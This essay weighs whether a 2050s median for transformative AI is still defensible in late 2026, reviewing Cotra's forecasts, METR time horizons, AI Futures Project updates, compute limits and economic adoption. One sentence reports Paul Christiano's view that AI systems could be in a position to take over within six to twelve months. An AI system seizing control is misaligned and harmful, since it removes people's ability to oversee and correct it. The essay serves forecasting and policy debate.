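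Alexander recommends treating forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. The former CHAI researcher thought that even a rough argument could justify a large update for somebody who began with almost no idea, if it had some real connection to the facts. Another participant objected that people can find a weak argument for any date, so finding one for a particular year should hardly change anyone's mind. Cotra's forecast supports both views, depending on which result a reader took from it. The median moved by ten years after she reconsidered a few inputs, so it deserved little weight. But her finding that transformative AI was plausible within twenty years, which was what Open Philanthropy had asked her to check, held up after every correction.

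## Whether a date in the 2050s is still defensible

Alexander wrote in February 2026 that a central date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. Since then, many forecasters have moved their dates even earlier. But they are predicting different things, from AI that writes all of a company's code to AI that can do nearly any mental work, and none is quite what Cotra set out to predict.

### Cotra's predictions for 2026

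Cotra now works at METR and publishes forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, up from just under five hours. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $110 billion a year by December, up from $30.5 billion a year earlier.

Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that if the leading company fired all its technical staff, its progress on benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She gave a 5% chance to AI that outperforms the world's leading expert in every field, in similar time and at similar cost. That is a more demanding target than the "virtual human" of her 2020 report, and its model gave transformative AI only an 8% chance by 2030.

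Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already looked much too conservative. METR had estimated a 12-hour horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, although the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had few tasks that long. Of the 19 tasks expected to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

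Cotra also gave a reason why progress might speed up beyond that point. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but teams routinely divide a year-long project into tasks of a few weeks. If most long projects can be divided this way, AI agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size. In Planned Obsolescence, she doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

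Cotra kept her 10% probability of full automation of AI research in 2026 and thought it much more likely over the following three to five years. Neither post gives a new median for transformative AI. But someone who thinks AI will probably take over AI research by about 2031 is no longer defending 2050, or even the 2040 Cotra gave in 2022, unless they expect a very long delay before that affects the economy.

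### From brain anchors to METR's trend

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but drops the comparison with the brain. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecaster relates METR's time horizons to the effective compute of the models that achieved them, decides what horizon an Automated Coder would need, and calculates the compute required. The simulation then estimates when a developer will have that much. It allows for slower growth in chips and staff, AI's help with research, and the chance that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

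The next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, also matches the best people at choosing experiments and learning from them, so it makes human AI researchers unnecessary. After that comes Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. The project describes its step from research skill to general ability as very rough.

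Extrapolating METR's time horizons leaves less room for disagreement than the anchors did. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. The two estimates differ by 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling time he was using. The medians of Cotra's short-horizon and long-horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart. The newer method is more precise but covers a narrower range of abilities, since METR's tasks are mostly software.

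The table gives median dates for the Automated Coder only. Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead are Kokotajlo's colleagues at the project.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | 2032 | none given |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | none given |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the first change mainly to faster progress in coding, as newly tested models stayed on the steeper trend that began in 2024. The medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

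In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. A simple version of the second uses Kokotajlo's estimates that AI made programmers 2 times as fast, that the speedup minus 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The speedup minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave similar dates, which he found reassuring. But he chose the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent estimates would be.

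The upper ends of these forecasts matter more for Alexander's claim than the medians. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030. Halstead's 90% date was January 2050, and Lifland's was October 2070. Lifland helped write *AI 2027*, yet six months after Alexander's essay he gave a one in ten chance that AI would not even take over coding until after 2070. The AI Futures Project says these dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would push them later. Alexander's claim that such a date is "no longer plausible" was therefore false in August if it means that no informed person gives the 2050s a serious chance.

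### The November revision

On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. The Chinese news article *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, the models' combined benchmark score had risen about 29 points a year, compared with 15 before, or 1.9 times as fast. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would be making progress 1.7 times as fast.

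Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher years before Lifland's August median for an Automated Coder, even though the researcher can do everything the coder can and more.

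One report changed these forecasts greatly, and their earlier history is another reason for caution. In April 2025 the project's model put a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028. Its December 2025 model moved full automation of coding three to five years later, and within a year the authors were again forecasting 2027, for a harder milestone. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues say they could not establish why the model was wrong. They still used it, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

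Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the most useful objection. He largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but he points out that they concern only the automation of AI research. People who expect late dates usually dispute the next step, from AI that is excellent at AI research to AI that is excellent at everything, because they think it requires data from outside AI research, which is slow to collect. METR's study provides no evidence on that step. Tadepalli also thinks more compute for experiments probably explains part of the speed-up that METR credited to AI.

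Others moved their dates after the same study. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her 2020 report, thinks AI systems could be in a position to take over within six to twelve months.

### How recent forecasts have scored

In October 2026 Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts from the previous eighteen months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Some examples:

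- Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- Most forecasters expected an 80% time horizon of three hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a combined rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. The two passed $100 billion in July.
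- In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published a solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

In her January list, Cotra also underestimated AI progress. By July, two of the three companies in her forecast had nearly reached its $110 billion figure. She had also thought AI would probably be unable to write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal in 2026, but by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. In her forecasts a year earlier, however, she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark she was asked about.

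Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) have also scored their own scenario, *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August they put it at 70% to 90%.

Todd's results are a good reason to distrust late dates based on doubts about AI's progress in mathematics or programming. They are weaker evidence against a date in the 2050s for transformative AI as Cotra defined it, since AI improves fastest in those two fields. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, so the forecasts closest to Cotra's definition were not too slow.

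### What could delay AI by decades

Developers may run out of chips to buy. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Wiblin explains that AI companies have grown faster than chip production by taking capacity away from phones, games and other computers. By 2030 they will be using so much of the chip and memory supply that this will largely stop working. The number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. Computation used to get about 30% cheaper every year, but the rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026. Cotra's forecast for the years after 2040 depended on falling prices more than on anything else, so this counts against her path as well as faster ones.

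Whitfill and colleagues calculated what slower growth in compute would do to METR's trend. Because they assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute too, their result is a simple proportion:

future growth of time horizon = past growth of time horizon × (future compute growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute grows half as fast, in logarithmic terms, the time horizon (the length of task AI can complete at a given reliability) takes twice as long to double. OpenAI's own spending projections show growth slowing after about 2028, which would delay AI that completes one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. The evidence that the horizon rises steadily with compute comes from only two families of models, and the forecast assumes that AI systems doing research can't speed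 up progress without more chips.

The same proportion can show how severe a slowdown would have to be. If the 50% horizon is 24 hours at the end of 2026, reaching the milestone of a working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 6.4 doublings. The next table starts from fivefold yearly growth in compute and shows the results for the recent doubling time of four months and the older one of seven.

| Yearly growth in compute from 2027 | Date, from 4-month doubling | Date, from 7-month doubling |
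|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, as now | early 2029 | late 2030 |
| 1.8-fold, as Cotra expected after 2025 | late 2032 | early 2037 |
| 1.28-fold | late 2040 | early 2051 |
| 1.15-fold | mid-2051 | late 2069 |

Even if compute growth had slowed as much as Cotra expected, AI would reach a year-long horizon on software tasks in the 2030s. To delay that until about 2050, compute growth would have to fall almost at once to between 15% and 28% a year. The supply of chip-printing machines grows about that fast, so the rate isn't absurd over the long run, but it allows for almost no improvement in the chips themselves. A chip shortage is therefore a good reason to add several years to a forecast, but not twenty. A year-long horizon on software tasks is also much less than transformative AI, so a late date has to depend mostly on what comes after that milestone.

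Automating AI research might not speed it up much. Wiblin mentions a researcher who could now do in an afternoon what took a year of a PhD a decade ago, yet the field has only kept up its old pace because the remaining problems are harder. If compute for experiments is the limit, a company could replace all its staff with AI and only double its rate of progress. METR's study weakens this argument, since progress at Anthropic has already roughly doubled with human staff still in place. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the public version, so outsiders can't fully check the finding that no bottleneck is in sight.

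The best argument for a late date concerns work with no quick way to tell success from failure. Reinforcement learning works well for code and mathematics but badly for running a business, where the results of a decision may take months to appear and have many causes. Wiblin collected what evidence there was by mid-2026:

- In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models ended with about $10,000. The designers thought a good human player could make more than $60,000.
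- An AI manager running a real café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them, and in two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000.
- On a test that asks for a month of office work from thousands of disorganised files, the best model met every requirement in about 3% of tasks.

METR's horizons also somewhat overstate AI's abilities. The people METR timed had never seen the code, and an employee who knew it well might need as little as a tenth of the time. METR's rule of thumb is that, at a model's 50% horizon, about a third of tasks are ones the model fails every time, so a company could not hand over all such work by letting the model try again.

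Models are getting better at messy work too. Wiblin describes the change as one from catastrophic failure to mere failure, and newer models have come out since July. Nobody has found a good way to measure whether the gap between their performance on messy and tidy tasks is narrowing or widening, which he considers one of the most important open questions about dates. His own forecast has moved about a year earlier during 2026. He finds full automation of AI research plausible in 2028 but still sees a real chance that slower progress lasts until the mid-2030s. He says some people in the industry expect superintelligence in 2028, while others think it is 15 to 25 years away, between 2041 and 2051.

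Surveys of academics give dates at least as late. In a 2023 survey reported by the AI Futures Project, the median forecast was 2047 for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for AI that can fully automate every occupation. These milestones are so similar that the 69-year gap between them suggests many respondents had not thought the question through. Researchers in the same field expected AI to solve a famous mathematics problem in about 2054, but OpenAI published its solution in 2026. On the public forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, the combined estimate in late 2025 was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

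Governments and companies could also deliberately delay transformative AI. Dario Amodei, Cotra's other adviser in 2020, announced on 30 November that Anthropic would delay its next large training run by six weeks and wait 14 days before using new models for research on capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the first measure delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The second, if kept up, would delay TED-AI by about four weeks. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about five months at most. Lifland wants an international agreement that slows development by many years. If one succeeded, transformative AI could arrive in the 2040s or later even if forecasters had been right about the technology.

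These considerations support a forecast with a long tail much better than a median in the 2050s. For AI that automates AI research, a median that late would require growth in compute to stall within a few years and AI to help very little with research. A 2050s median is easier to defend for transformative AI in Cotra's sense, because AI could soon do most research while factories, laws and messy work still hold the economy back for decades. But Cotra had a different reason for putting the date near 2050. She thought the computation would be too expensive until then.

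### Testing the forecast against the economy

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that raises economic growth from about 3% a year to more than 30%. A much smaller rise could come just from companies building data centres, because that spending counts towards GDP whether or not the AI makes anybody more productive. But when Todd reviewed the forecasts in October 2026, AI had not had a large effect on GDP or employment, so transformative AI had not arrived.

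Adoption helps explain why. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than most forecasters expected, and he predicted 12% by 2027. If the share kept doubling every two years, it would pass 90% at the end of 2033. But using AI for a task is much less than handing the task over to it, and new technologies usually spread more slowly as they reach the most reluctant users. Slow adoption could easily put years between AGI and transformative AI, but at this pace it would not by itself explain a gap of twenty years.

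None of this settles whether 2050 was a good median. Cotra's forecast and one centred on 2030 both made it likely that growth would still be ordinary in 2026. If one forecaster had given transformative AI a 2% chance of arriving by now and another 15%, its absence would favour the first by only 98 to 85. Arrival in 2030 would count heavily against Cotra, but she gave it an 8% chance, and events to which a good forecaster gives that chance should happen about one time in twelve.

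Cotra's predicted path is easier to check. For the medium-horizon anchor, her inputs imply that the largest run of 2026 would use about 7 × 10^26 FLOP of physical compute, with algorithms eight times as efficient as in 2020, for an effective compute of 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs probably used between 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and estimates of algorithmic progress since 2020 from the MIT experiments and from Epoch range from 86-fold to 730-fold. Effective compute is therefore between 9 × 10^28 and 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, or 15 to 330 times what she expected. Her inputs reach those levels between about 2029 and 2032, so after six years developers are three to six years ahead of her schedule.

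Under Cotra's estimate of the training requirement, this much compute had only about a one-in-ten chance of being enough. If growth continues, effective compute will pass the middle of her distribution in the early 2030s. Each further year without transformative AI would then be evidence against her estimate, or against her assumption that transformative AI arrives at about the time somebody can afford to train it.
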